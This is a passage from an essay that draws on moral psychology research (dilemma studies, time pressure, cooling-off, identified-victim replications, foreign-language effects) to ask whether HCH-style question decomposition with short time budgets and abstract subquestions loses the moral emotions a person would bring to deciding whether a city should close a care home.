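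The kind of sympathy matters as well. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* found that empathic concern predicted people's answers, but their tendency to become distressed by others' suffering or to take others' perspective did not. Empathic concern is closer to Bloom's rational compassion than to the empathy he attacks. A tree of kind but undistressed nodes might therefore keep much of the resistance to sacrifice that these studies measured. This could conflict with Bloom's hope that compassion joined to reasoning would favour the larger number.

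People could refuse because they pity the victim or because they recoil from the act. In *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) used a questionnaire that separately measures how much people dislike watching others suffer and how much they dislike performing harmful acts. According to Bostyn and colleagues' summary of the findings, people high in empathic concern refuse because they are more averse to the act, rather than out of concern for the victim. The 2013 study, by contrast, had concluded that concern for potential victims was crucial.

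If aversion to the act is what counts, the difference between the tree and a solitary reader shrinks. The reader who spends a day with the file advises the city whether to close the home, but doesn't move anyone out herself. She is almost as far from the act as the node who counts the names. Letters from the residents would increase her pity, but might do little to produce the kind of aversion people feel in the footbridge case.

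### Emotions that pull apart

Patients with ventromedial damage keep some of their emotions, which may even grow stronger. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything, so a player who cared only about the money would accept any offer. These patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that they are turning down the utilitarian option in this game, so a general weakening of emotion can't explain both results.

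Koenigs and colleagues answer that the damage weakens feelings of concern for others but leaves people quick to anger when provoked. The game involves the patient's own money, while the dilemmas concern imaginary strangers. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007), in *Response to Greene*, also propose a split between moral sentiments, which they think explains the results better than a conflict between emotion and reason.

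A node has not been cheated herself, and any indignation she feels is on behalf of the residents. If she feels anger but no pity, she might condemn the officials and recommend disciplining them without caring much whether the home stays open. If she feels pity but no anger, she might approve the closure on condition that the city finds everyone a comfortable room, and if she feels neither, she could approve it without conditions.

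Empathy makes people favour whoever is in view, as it did with Sheri in Batson's experiment. A moving letter from a dental patient in constant pain might likewise turn a reader against the residents. In that case, removing empathy would make the tree *more* likely to keep the home open.

Guilt should bear most directly on the city's promise, but the dilemma studies provide little evidence about promise-keeping. Kahane and colleagues wrote five statements about lying and breaking promises. People's answers to these formed a cluster separate from their answers about harm and helping, which suggests that a person's willingness to sacrifice someone is a poor guide to her willingness to break her word. The researchers left these statements out of the final scale, partly because almost everyone thinks a promise may sometimes be broken. Their results therefore can't show whether people with little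 capacity for guilt would treat the promise to the residents more lightly.

In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Cummins and Cummins, 2012), participants who rated attractive photographs before answering dilemmas refused more often than those who had not. If revulsion at harm makes people refuse, cheering them up should make them refuse less. The emotion was incidental to the dilemmas, but the result is another sign that more feeling does not simply mean more revulsion.

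### A lost home against thousands of short waits

Sacrificial dilemmas nearly always weigh some deaths against a larger number of deaths. Even a firm opponent of aggregation can think it better to save five people than one, since each of the five has as much to lose as the one. She could push the stranger off the footbridge and still refuse to evict anyone to shorten dental queues for many others.

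The utilitarianism scale does not fill this gap. Its closest item is about whether a government should briefly use political oppression if nothing else would secure the people's overall happiness. Someone might agree because she thinks each citizen would gain a great deal, so her agreement doesn't show that she would add up tiny gains.

A real decision came closer to the care-home case. In 1990 the state of Oregon drafted a list of medical treatments, ranked largely by benefit per dollar, to decide what its health programme for poor people would cover. The draft ranked capping teeth above removing an inflamed appendix, because the state could cap many teeth for the price of one operation. People found this absurd, and the state changed its method, though some blamed faulty cost data as well as the arithmetic. The officials had estimated each cost and benefit separately, much as nodes would,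 and people objected because they saw the resulting ranking. But nobody measured what the officials or their critics felt, and a person could find the ranking absurd without feeling strongly about it.

No study appears to have asked people with brain damage, or people told to suppress their emotions, to choose between a few grave losses and many small gains. Experimenters could test this by giving everyone the care-home file, telling half of them to stay detached, and setting the number of dental patients at 40, 4,000 or 400,000. If detachment makes people aggregate, detached readers should approve the closure much more often as the number rises, while the others respond less to it. If detachment only makes people less reluctant to evict, detached readers should approve more often than the others at every number, even at 40.

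## Whether a budget of minutes weakens moral emotion

Greene's dual-process model, in its original form, predicts that a time limit would make people in HCH rely more on moral emotion, even though someone with ten minutes to answer cannot dwell on a resident's fear of losing her room. If gut reactions come quickly and the weighing of costs and benefits comes slowly, hurried people should judge mostly by gut reaction. A tree of hurried people would then refuse to evict a resident more often than the same person would with a free week.

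Psychologists have tested this prediction many times, usually by rushing or distracting people while they answer sacrificial dilemmas.

### Rushed answers to dilemmas

Early evidence favoured Greene. In *Time and moral judgment* (2011), Suter and Hertwig gave 67 people either a short or a long fixed time for each dilemma, and told another 80 either to answer swiftly or to deliberate thoroughly. Faster answers were more deontological, but only in dilemmas like the footbridge, which, unlike closing a care home, require someone to manhandle an innocent person and use his death as a means.

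A much larger study, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* by Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, found that neither time pressure nor cognitive load changed people's moral judgments or their donations. More than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States answered four trolley-type dilemmas and decided four times whether to keep some money or give it to charity. In one experiment, some had to answer quickly and others had to wait. In another, some answered under cognitive load, meaning they had to do a demanding mental task at the same time. A node who has to keep several subanswers in mind is under a load of this sort.

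Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, differ on statistical significance but report nearly the same overall effect when both results are in the same units. *Intuitive deontology?* (2025), by Alina Fahrenwaldt and three colleagues, covers 731 effects from 139 studies and reports that the odds of a deontological answer were 1.18 times as high when people relied on intuition, a small but statistically significant effect. A smaller meta-analysis covers 109 effects from 68 studies, with 14,003 participants, and reports no significant effect.

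| | *Intuitive deontology?* | Smaller meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect (standard deviations) | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Range of values that fit the data (95% confidence interval) | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| If half of the people who deliberate refuse the sacrifice, share of the others who refuse | 54% | 53% |

The larger analysis has more data, which makes its range narrow enough to lie entirely above zero. The two analyses also selected studies differently. The smaller one left out studies that asked people what they would do and kept those that asked what is right or acceptable. That selection fits HCH better because the top node has to say whether the city should close the home.

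Even these small averages may be too high. In the smaller analysis, journals seemed to have published few small studies that contradicted Greene, and a standard correction that added 17 hypothetical ones lowered the average to −0.02. The effect was no clearer in the personal dilemmas that Greene considers the best test, where it averaged 0.03. But it reached 0.11 in studies whose authors had checked that the hurry or distraction worked, so a weak effect remains possible.

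Hurry therefore seems to change the verdicts of at most a few people in a hundred. This effect is too small to support Greene's original prediction for HCH, and it gives no support to the idea that hurry makes people more willing to sacrifice someone. But these studies pooled people's conclusions, and feelings might change without changing conclusions. A rushed reader might react more strongly to what she has read but understand less of it, and the two effects could cancel out.

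Research on response times also suggests that feeling and calculation don't happen one after the other. Baron and Gürçay reanalysed 24 studies in a meta-analysis. People usually take longer to give an answer that is unusual for them, so Baron and Gürçay estimated response times for cases where a person is equally likely to give either answer. In this comparison, utilitarian answers were no slower than deontological ones. Some of the dilemmas asked whether to lie under oath or break a solemn vow for a better result, which is closer to the city's promise than pushing a man off a bridge.

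Baron and Gürçay conclude that moral rules and the greater good compete throughout a decision. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, people under cognitive load were still less confident when the two conflicted, which suggests that they had noticed both without much thought. A hurried top node who reads about the promise and the patients might also feel drawn both ways at once.

A hurried person may still find it easier to overlook people she cannot picture. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* combines experiments in which 12,711 people could lie for their own benefit. Relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by about 46% when the victims were abstract, but had no significant effect when they were concrete. The 40,000 dental patients are very abstract victims, so a rushed node might neglect them in particular. But the participants gained by lying, and hurry may simply have made them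 more selfish, which matters less for a node because it gains nothing from either verdict.

In *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2023) argues that self-preservation explains much of what people do intuitively. In his meta-analysis, intuition makes people avoid harming others, especially when they might be harmed themselves as a result. If he is right, the quick reluctance to harm others seen in some experiments may be weaker in a node, who risks nothing by recommending that strangers lose their home.

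### Anger that misses its target

A game in which people can punish a partner who has let them down is a closer test of indignation at a broken promise than dilemmas about killing, which provide little evidence about that emotion.

In the experiments of Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, each participant played 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate. In the first experiment, both gained 10 cents if both cooperated. If only one did, the other gained 20 cents at her expense and she lost 10. Each participant could then spend up to five cents to take away ten times as much from her partner. (The partners were really a computer program.)

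The researchers call it moral punishment when someone who cooperated punishes a partner who didn't. But some people punish no matter what their partner does, so a simple count of punishments would be misleading. In the researchers' model, a betrayed player punishes because of the betrayal with probability P. If she doesn't, she may still punish indiscriminately with probability b. The total is

P(punish) = P + (1 − P) × b

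With made-up numbers, P = 0.40 and b = 0.10 give a total of 46%. P = 0.34 and b = 0.18 give the same total to the nearest percentage point, but less of this punishment is a response to the betrayal.

Time pressure produced a change of this kind in an experiment with 206 participants. About half had five seconds for each decision, and the others had no time limit. Under time pressure, P was lower and b was higher. Time pressure also made people who had failed to cooperate more likely to punish partners who had cooperated. In a second experiment with 508 people, half had to wait 30 seconds and think before deciding on a punishment. Their P was higher than that of people who could decide at once.

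Stinginess alone cannot explain the effect of time pressure, because hurried people spent more readily on indiscriminate punishment. They seem to have matched their punishments less well to what their partners had done. If indignation works the same way, a hurried person at an HCH node might feel as much anger as an unhurried one but direct less of it at the people who broke the promise. Her anger would then be weaker evidence that the city had wronged anyone.

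This game differs from the care home in several ways. The players were the victims of the betrayal, they had to pay to punish, and the researchers recorded their punishments rather than their anger. The effects were also small. Earlier research on anger about money has given mixed results. Philippsen and colleagues cite experiments on the ultimatum game, where rejecting an unfair offer costs both players their money. People under cognitive load rejected more unfair offers in some of these experiments, and fewer or about the same number in others.

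What people think about may matter more than how long they think. In a third experiment, Philippsen and colleagues told some participants to think about fairness during the pause and others to think about their own interests. The second group was less likely to punish a betrayal. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes an experiment in which people who thought about the reasons for their answers became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. More time might therefore lead a top node to give the promise more weight, but a node whose only task is to estimate the cost of the closure would probably use any extra minutes to think about the cost.

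### How long compassion takes

Most of this research compares decisions made in a few seconds with decisions that take a few seconds longer. In the first experiment by Philippsen and colleagues, the typical punishment decision took 2.4 seconds under time pressure and 3.5 seconds without it. People who had to wait and think typically answered after 37 seconds. A node with 15 minutes has about 24 times as long, so she is a slow and careful thinker by the standards of these experiments. For HCH, the experiments are mostly useful only for learning whether feelings need more than a few seconds to arise.

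Some moral emotions need more time than others. In 2009 Mary Helen Immordino-Yang, Damasio and colleagues scanned people's brains while they felt compassion or admiration. Cascio (2009) summarises the findings in *Social Networking and the Brain* as showing that people respond very quickly to another person's physical pain but much more slowly to emotional pain. Cascio worried that fast-moving media might not give people time to feel appropriate compassion. The same worry applies to an HCH node with 90 seconds.

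But "slowly" here means within seconds, so the delay would hardly matter to a node with 15 minutes. According to *Neural Basis of Moral Elevation Demonstrated through Inter-Subject Synchronization of Cortical Activity*, participants watched full-length videos before the scan, then saw only reminders in the scanner and tried to bring the feeling back. The study therefore timed how quickly a feeling returns, and a person new to the case may need much longer. In USC Dornsife's *Nobler Instincts Take Time*, Damasio said that other groups still had to replicate the work.

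The likely reason for the delay matters more for HCH than its exact length. *Correlations between social-emotional feelings and anterior insula activity* explains that an observer can feel compassion for a painful injury while knowing almost nothing about the injured person. To feel compassion for social pain, the observer has to work out what an event means in the context of a person's whole life. A resident's distress at leaving the home is mostly social pain. It depends on how long she has lived there, what she gave up to move in, and who eats breakfast with her.

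A node has to read about all this before she can respond to it. Twelve half-page letters come to about 1,800 words, which take seven and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

| Time budget | What a node could read at that speed |
|---|---|
| 90 seconds | Two letters and part of a third |
| 10 minutes | All twelve, with two and a half minutes left for everything else |
| 15 minutes | All twelve, with seven and a half minutes left |

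With 90 seconds, a node could be moved by one or two residents and know nothing about the others. Fifteen minutes would be enough for her to feel something for all twelve, if somebody gave her the letters and she didn't spend the time on the patient lists. She would have much less time to do the same for the patients, and almost none if they had written letters too.

### Ten minutes to calm down

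A longer budget could also weaken a feeling, because anger often fades. Grimm and Mengel (2010) tested this in *Let me sleep on it* with 168 students in Maastricht who played the ultimatum game for ten euros. Half of the pairs played without a break. In the other pairs, the player who received the offer then spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire before she could reply.

| Offer | Accepted at once | Accepted after about ten minutes |
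|---|---|---|
| 1 euro | 0% | 66% |
| 2 euros | 16% | 75% |

The content of the questionnaire made no detectable difference, whether students answered questions about things like their favourite colour, did puzzles like those in intelligence tests, or gave their opinions on social justice. The percentages come from few people, because only 42 students in each condition received an offer and many of the offers were higher than this. Still, the difference is striking for such a short break. Grimm and Mengel mention that public administrations often announce bad news on Friday afternoons, when nobody can react until Monday, and a city that wanted to close a care home quietly could do the same.

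Longer delays have not had a consistently stronger effect. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* describes a large internet experiment in which players had 24 hours to reconsider an unfair offer. The wait led to fewer rejections when players were dividing lottery tickets for several large prizes, but made little difference when they were dividing ordinary sums of cash. In the research that Philippsen and colleagues review, some delays reduced rejections, others had no effect, and in one study people who had waited rejected more offers.

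What people do during the delay may explain part of this. Grimm and Mengel's students spent their ten minutes on something else, whereas the players who became more likely to punish a betrayal were told to think about the punishment. Someone who puts the care-home file aside for ten minutes to answer her email may come back calmer, but she may come back angrier if she spends that time rereading the promise.

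This complicates the argument about HCH. If anger at the city fades within a day, a person with a week to decide may feel less of it at the end than a node who has to answer within ten minutes of reading the letters. The short budget could then leave the tree with more anger than the person it is supposed to imitate, whereas the argument depends on the tree having less.

It is also unclear which reaction a good procedure should follow. Singer would probably say that the student who accepts two euros after a break has stopped punishing a stranger at her own expense. A sentimentalist could reply that the offer is as unfair as it was ten minutes earlier, and that the student has only remembered that she wants the money. Grimm and Mengel raise the same difficulty when they ask what the earlier decision shows if the later one shows what people really prefer. Christiano's standard favours whatever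 Hugh would endorse on full reflection, which a break alone does not provide.

### Quick and slow answers to factual questions

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes a project that set out to compare people's fast judgments with their slow ones. It argues that an AI that makes decisions as a human would is promising only if it imitates careful judgments. These are slow to collect, because each may take hours of someone's time. The researchers hoped that a program could learn to predict them from a few slow answers and many fast ones. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* links this to distillation, in which developers train a fast system to predict the answers of a slower, amplified one.

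More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments. Some had to estimate and compare quantities, for example to judge whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and could search the internet. Everyone gave a probability quickly and could then revise it twice.

| Task | First answer after | Last answer after |
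|---|---|---|
| Estimating quantities | 15 seconds | 4 minutes 15 seconds |
| Checking political statements | 30 seconds | 8 minutes |

People could finish before these time limits. The slow answers were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had expected. People often started at 50% and became more confident in one direction or the other.

None of the questions was moral, and there is no particular reason to think that moral questions behave in the same way. Someone thinking about a moral question may have a change of heart partway through, which doesn't happen when estimating the weight of a whale. If moral questions did behave in the same way, cutting a node's budget from eight minutes to 30 seconds would lose little, because she would already have reached most of her conclusions by then. The researchers also warn that their data have serious limitations, and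 even their slow answers took minutes rather than days.

Their method could work for moral questions, since they note that slow judgments need not be about objective facts. Researchers could show people the care-home file, ask for a verdict after ten minutes, an hour and a week, and record how angry or sorry they felt each time. If most people kept their first verdict, a budget of minutes would look much less worrying.

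### What only a longer wait can tell

Once a reader has the facts, pity or indignation may take only seconds to arise, so a budget of minutes leaves room for it. Finding out whether she still stands by the feeling can take days, which the budget does not allow. She might read the letters on Monday and be furious with the city, then be less angry but still uneasy on Tuesday after a night's sleep. A friend might then tell her what it was like to wait months for a dentist. By the end of the week she might pity the patients more than she did, or find that the broken promise still bothers her most.

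The tree can do part of what a good friend would do, because the top node can ask another node to put the patients' case as strongly as possible. But the other node is a copy of the same person, with the same experiences. If Hugh has never had a bad toothache, neither has anyone he can consult in the tree. In the version where Christiano imagined spending a few days on each question, he could at least talk to people who were not copies of himself.

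Second thoughts are harder to delegate. If the top node asks another copy to reconsider her anger, the copy reads a note about it, and perhaps the letters, and has a first reaction of her own. Even if the top node asked a hundred copies, each would have only a first reaction, and none would learn whether the anger lasts until morning, which may be useful evidence.

For example, suppose that anger at a real wrong lasts overnight 80% of the time, and that anger caused by a misleading letter lasts overnight 30% of the time. A reader who is angry on Monday, and thinks the two explanations equally likely, should become 73% confident that the wrong is real if she is still angry on Tuesday. If her anger has gone, her confidence should fall to 22%. A hundred copies of her who read the same letter on Monday evening would probably all be angry in either case, so their agreement would not help her.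 The percentages are invented, and real wrongs may not provoke more lasting anger than misleading letters do, since people can hold a grudge over nothing for years.

Researchers have rushed people through moral dilemmas, distracted them and deprived them of sleep, but studies of sleep deprivation don't show how sleeping on a decision would change it. The cooling-off experiments come closer, though they concern small sums of the participants' own money. It is therefore hard to predict how second thoughts would change a verdict about the home. The person with a week will be more willing than the tree to close it if second thoughts mostly calm her anger at the city, and less willing if they mostly deepen her sense of what twelve people are about to lose.

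## Whether abstract questions weaken moral emotion

Even with a week to think, a node will feel nothing for the residents if her question barely mentions them. The person who splits a question decides how much detail to pass on, and length limits and the need for secrecy both encourage her to leave most of it out.

### One question at three levels

One subquestion in the care-home case is how badly a forced move affects a resident. The top node could word it in at least three ways.

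| Wording | What a reader has to respond to |
|---|---|
| How badly would it affect Joan Pritchard, who is 86, to leave her room? | One old woman, and a room that is easy to picture |
| How badly would it affect 12 residents to leave their care home? | A familiar kind of place and loss, but nobody in particular |
| How bad is it for a group of size n to suffer loss L? | Two symbols |

A reader of the first question may well pity Joan. The second might move a reader whose grandmother lived in a care home, though part of her feeling would be about her grandmother. The third gives a reader nothing to pity, since L could stand for a lost home or a late filling. A node who gives the obvious answer, n × L, has assumed that losses add up, although nobody in the tree decided to assume it.

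None of the three mentions the promise, so none gives the reader grounds for indignation. A subquestion about the promise could also arouse little indignation if it replaced "the city told Joan in writing that the room was hers for life" with "party B gave party A an assurance".

The wordings also give the reader different amounts of information. Joan's age is relevant to how well she would cope with a move, so someone who worries more about her than about a "group of size n" may do so only because they know more about her. Many experiments on abstract wording have the same problem.

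### Blame in the abstract

Abstract wording can greatly change a moral verdict. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, asked students at the University of Utah to imagine Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. Some students were asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% of them said that Bill was fully morally responsible.

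The two majorities contradict each other, because if nobody in Universe A can be responsible, Bill can't be either. Bill's story was longer than the abstract question, so some students might have forgotten which universe he lived in. When Nichols and Knobe cut the story to one sentence in which Bill stabs his family, 50% still said he could be fully responsible, compared with 14% who said this of people in general. That comparison involved only 41 students, but other researchers have since replicated the main experiment.

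To test whether emotion made the difference, Nichols and Knobe compared students' judgments of two specific people, one who stalks and rapes a stranger and one who cheats on his taxes. Most students thought that in Universe A the rapist could be fully responsible but the tax cheat could not. In a universe where human decisions are not completely caused, most thought both could be. Both questions were concrete, so concreteness alone cannot explain why the answers differed in Universe A.

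Emotion is only a possible explanation. Rape is a far graver wrong than tax fraud as well as a more upsetting one, so the difference in gravity could also explain the results. Feltz and Cova (2014), in *Moral responsibility and free will*, pooled studies of this kind and concluded that beliefs about free will are largely robust to emotional reactions. Nichols and Knobe also discuss the possibility that people may have an unemotional way of judging particular cases that they can't apply to general questions. If so, a tree that asked only general questions would lose that way of judging, even if emotion played no part.

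Nichols and Knobe tentatively treat the judgment about Bill as a "performance error", in which strong emotion stops people from applying their own theory correctly. *Explaining Compatibilist Intuitions About Moral Responsibility* objects that emotion's role in a judgment does not by itself show that the judgment is an error. Nichols and Knobe themselves offer a good analogy for the opposing view when they point out that nobody would study people's ability to speak by asking them theoretical questions about syntax. A decent person may answer a general question about blame poorly, just as a fluent speaker may poorly explain the grammar she uses without effort.

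They also describe a mixed case, in which someone judging whether some poems are moving discovers that her best friend wrote one of them. Her feelings about the poems are part of how she judges, but her feelings about the friend interfere. A reader moved by both Joan's loss and her phrasing is in a similar position, and an abstract question removes both influences.

Full reflection might not settle which judgment to keep. Nichols and Knobe explained the conflict to 19 people and asked them to choose. Ten kept the general principle and nine the judgment about Bill. If Hugh would be as divided as this group, Christiano's standard does not clearly favour either wording.

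Hugh might answer no to the question "Can an official be to blame for a decision that the budget forced on her?" but then blame a particular official after reading that she signed both the promise and the eviction notices. Abstract questions could therefore make the tree's answers too lenient towards officials. They would affect the judgement of the closure less directly, since a decision can be wrong even if nobody is to blame for it.

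### Does a name make a difference?

Many psychologists have thought that people care more about an identified victim than about an unidentified or statistical one. This is hard to test because identifying someone usually means describing her, as with Joan's age. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, avoided this problem by telling participants nothing about the victims. In their laboratory study, participants could make up for other people's losses of money, and they did so more readily if it was already settled who the losers were than if that was still to be decided.

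Nichols and Knobe describe a similar experiment on anger, also by Small and Loewenstein. People who had cooperated in a game could penalise one player who had not, and they drew a number to pick that player. Some set the penalty before drawing and others afterwards. They learned nothing about the player from the number, but those who drew first set harsher penalties and reported more anger and blame. If this is right, a node might react more strongly to a question about "resident 7" than to one about "a resident", although both phrases are two words long.

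*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) is the best-known study of calculation and sympathy. According to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, participants in its four experiments earned $5 for a short survey about technology and could then give some of it to charity. Some first learned that people tend to give more to an identifiable victim than to statistical ones. They gave less to the identifiable victim, but no more to statistical victims. *Numeracy as a precursor to prosocial behavior* (2011) cites this work and a later study as showing that people primed to deliberate feel less empathy and donate less than people primed to feel.

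This would be worse for HCH than a shift of sympathy from the residents to the patients, because nodes in a calculating frame of mind would care less about Joan without caring more about the 40,000.

But FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as a failure. Whether a victim was identified explained none of the variation in the replication's results, and the data were compatible with it explaining at most 0.3%. If people don't favour identified victims, there is no bias for a warning to correct.

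A second replication had a similar result. Kogut and Ritov's *The identified victim effect* (2005) found that people were most distressed when a victim was both single and identified. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 2,003 Americans. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, the replication found no evidence that people were more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

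In a signed peer review, Gilad Feldman, who co-authored both replications, cites a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects that found an average correlation of only .05 between identification and helping. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies to allow for publication bias, the average fell to .002.

So putting Joan's name in a subquestion will probably change the answer little, if at all. This removes one worry about short messages, but it also means the easiest remedy for them, adding a name, probably won't help much. Participants in these studies mostly decided whether to give money, however, whereas a node has to judge whether a city is doing wrong. A reader can also learn more from a letter than from a name. If Joan writes that she can find the bathroom in the dark in this building but would be lost in another, the reader learns what a move would mean for her and may pity her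 for that reason.

### Twelve people and 40,000

Feeling may have more influence on how people respond to numbers. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) distinguishes valuing things by feeling from valuing them by calculation. People who rely on feeling notice whether there is something to care about, but hardly respond to how much of it there is. The value they assign jumps when the number goes from zero to one, then stays almost flat. When people calculate, the value they assign rises more steadily with the number.

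A simple formula shows how this could affect the care-home verdict. Suppose a loss or gain of size w to each of n people has total weight w × nᵏ. With k = 1, the total doubles when the number of people doubles, as in ordinary calculation. With k = 0, the number makes no difference once anyone is affected. Let L be what each of the 12 residents loses and B what each of the 40,000 patients gains. The home should stay open if L × 12ᵏ > B × 40,000ᵏ, or equivalently if L/B > (40,000/12)ᵏ.

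| k | The home stays open if losing it is worse than waiting slightly longer by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 1 (calculation) | 3,333 |
| 0.5 | 58 |
| 0.25 | 7.6 |
| 0 (a pure step function) | 1 |

The formula is only an illustration, but it makes the disagreement precise. Someone who relies entirely on feeling only needs to know that losing a home is worse than waiting a little longer for a filling, and nearly everybody thinks so. Someone who calculates also needs to know how many times worse it is. She closes the home if her answer is 1,000 and keeps it open if her answer is 5,000. Asking about "a group of size n" more or less sets k to 1, so this is the effect of abstract wording that leads most directly to aggregative verdicts.

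However, opponents of aggregation should be wary of relying on feeling to support their view. With k = 0, evicting 1,200 people is no worse than evicting 12, or one. Few philosophers who refuse to add up tiny benefits would also refuse to count grave losses.

Calculation also has a weakness, because someone has to supply the ratio of L to B. *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* reports that judgments based on feeling are better described as rankings than measurements, which helps explain why they respond so little to number. A reader who is moved may therefore be sure that eviction is worse than a delayed filling but have no idea whether it is 50 or 5,000 times worse. But a node who sees only the letter L can't even rank the two. The abstract question makes the multiplication easy but leaves out what she would need to know to choose the ratio.

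### Picturing the harm

Greene says in WGBH's *Why Mental Pictures Can Sway Your Moral Judgment* (2012) that emotional responses "have to be triggered by something". He suggests that people may hear a description, picture the event and respond to the picture. If so, nobody will feel much about "loss L" because there is nothing to picture.

Greene and the psychologist Elinor Amit tested this idea in *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* (2012). About 40 people answered sacrificial dilemmas while doing a memory task, in which they judged whether each item in a series matched the one two places earlier. The items were either drawings of shapes, which compete with mental pictures, or the names of the shapes. People approved of more sacrifices while remembering drawings than while remembering names or doing no memory task. Remembering names made no detectable difference compared with doing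 no memory task. In a separate experiment with about 50 people, those whose visual memory was strong compared with their verbal memory approved of fewer sacrifices (r = −.37).

In a third experiment, 370 people answered questions online about what they had pictured. Of these, 342 had pictured the events. In the footbridge dilemma, they pictured the one person more vividly than the five, with an average rating of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that the two images were equally vivid. In a switch dilemma, the average was 3.8, close to equal. The difference in imagery accounted for part of the difference in moral judgments, but a good deal of it remained unexplained.

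Amit and Greene point out that the word "chair" covers everything from beanbags to electric chairs, but a picture of a chair has to show a particular kind. Similarly, a reader who pictures the closure will probably see someone packing up a room, while 40,000 slightly shorter waits are hard to picture. Mental pictures would then favour the residents even if the file described both groups equally well.

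The experiments don't show that imagery works through emotion. Amit and Greene offer a second explanation, construal-level theory, and did not try to separate it from the first. The theory holds that people can think about the same event more or less abstractly, and that abstract thought draws attention to the goal of an action and concrete thought to the means. An abstract question might therefore make a node favour the closure because she is thinking about shorter queues, regardless of what she feels.

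The perspective from which people picture an event may also matter. In *The perspective-simulating mind*, people who pictured the footbridge as onlookers found the push more acceptable than people who pictured it through their own eyes. Perspective was not linked in this way to judgments of the switch, and it had no meaningful link to what people were willing to do. The footbridge finding is a correlation, but it matters for HCH because a node who advises a city is always something of an onlooker. Even a vivid account of the eviction might leave her less reluctant than if she pictured carrying Joan's furniture out herself.

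People with aphantasia have little or no visual imagery. Ji and Radomsky (2026) had 32 people with aphantasia and 48 without it write out and elaborate a sentence wishing harm on someone they loved. The results suggest that people with aphantasia may be less prone to react to such imagined harm. If Hugh has aphantasia, so does every copy of him, and concrete wording might help his tree less than other people's. But Hugh would not picture the residents on full reflection either, so his aphantasia would not make the tree depart from his considered judgment.

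### Dilemmas in a second language

People also give different answers when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. This is a useful comparison for HCH because the facts stay the same while the words may carry fewer associations. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, by Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), combined 97 effects from 46 samples with 9,672 participants. Using a foreign language made answers more utilitarian by 0.23 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.32 for dilemmas about personal harm, like the footbridge, and 0.11 for impersonal ones. If half of the people reading in their own language approved of a sacrifice, about 64% of those reading in a foreign language would approve in personal dilemmas and about 55% in impersonal ones.

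Closing a care home is an impersonal harm, so the smaller figure is more relevant. Zhu and colleagues say that there was no effect in impersonal dilemmas, but their plausible range (0.03 to 0.20) lies above zero. The effect was 0.27 when people answered on a rating scale and 0.05 when they chose between two options. A node who rates how wrong the closure would be might therefore be more affected than one who has to say yes or no.

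One explanation is that a foreign language stirs weaker feelings, since people learn their first language among family and may associate its words with praise, scolding and affection. But reading in a foreign language could also encourage people to think more carefully, which would probably help a node, or make them miss part of the story, which would not.

The comparison is also imperfect because someone who reads about the footbridge in her second language still knows that a man is about to fall to his death, while a node who reads about "loss L" loses the story as well as the associations. The foreign-language studies may therefore understate the effect of replacing people with symbols.

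### Correcting for whoever is vivid

Whether abstract wording helps or harms the residents depends on how the tree describes everyone else. In the experiments on lying, reliance on intuition made dishonesty more common only when the victims were abstract. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* reports that it also made the lies bigger in those cases, by 0.26 standard deviations. One proposed explanation is that people intuitively want to treat a concrete victim decently, which cancels out the temptation to lie. The evidence is uneven, because the studies were not evenly divided between the two kinds of victim and their results varied a lot. But if the explanation is right, people lose a kind of protection when they are described abstractly, as the patients would in a file with letters from Joan and a table of waiting times.

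Critics of moral emotion can therefore welcome abstract questions as a correction. Small (2010) argues that sympathy becomes a bias when some needs evoke disproportionate feeling, and notes that chronic poverty seems to move people less than sudden disaster. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), Small and colleagues thought that society would often do better to spread money across victims so that each extra dollar does the most good. A formula in n and L treats a resident and a patient alike, and seeing a photograph of either doesn't change its result.

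The failed replications weaken this reply, at least as it applies to names. If identifying a person has almost no effect on how much people give, there is little favouritism toward named people to correct. The reply is stronger when the problem is insensitivity to number, which could lead a reader to neglect 40,000 people even if their losses were serious.

It also assumes that impartial calculation will come with enough concern for everyone. Loewenstein and Small's *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man* describes sympathy as caring but irrational, and deliberation as rational but uncaring. The people at the nodes would still have to be kind, as they would under Bloom's rational compassion.

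Abstract wording can remove some details and keep others. The top node could ask, "Should a city break a written promise of a home for life to 12 frail people to shorten minor dental waits for 40,000 others?" This leaves out Joan's name and her prose style but keeps the promise, the frailty and the numbers. At 24 words, it falls between the length Christiano thought fairly safe and the length he thought unsafe, but it reveals the original question.

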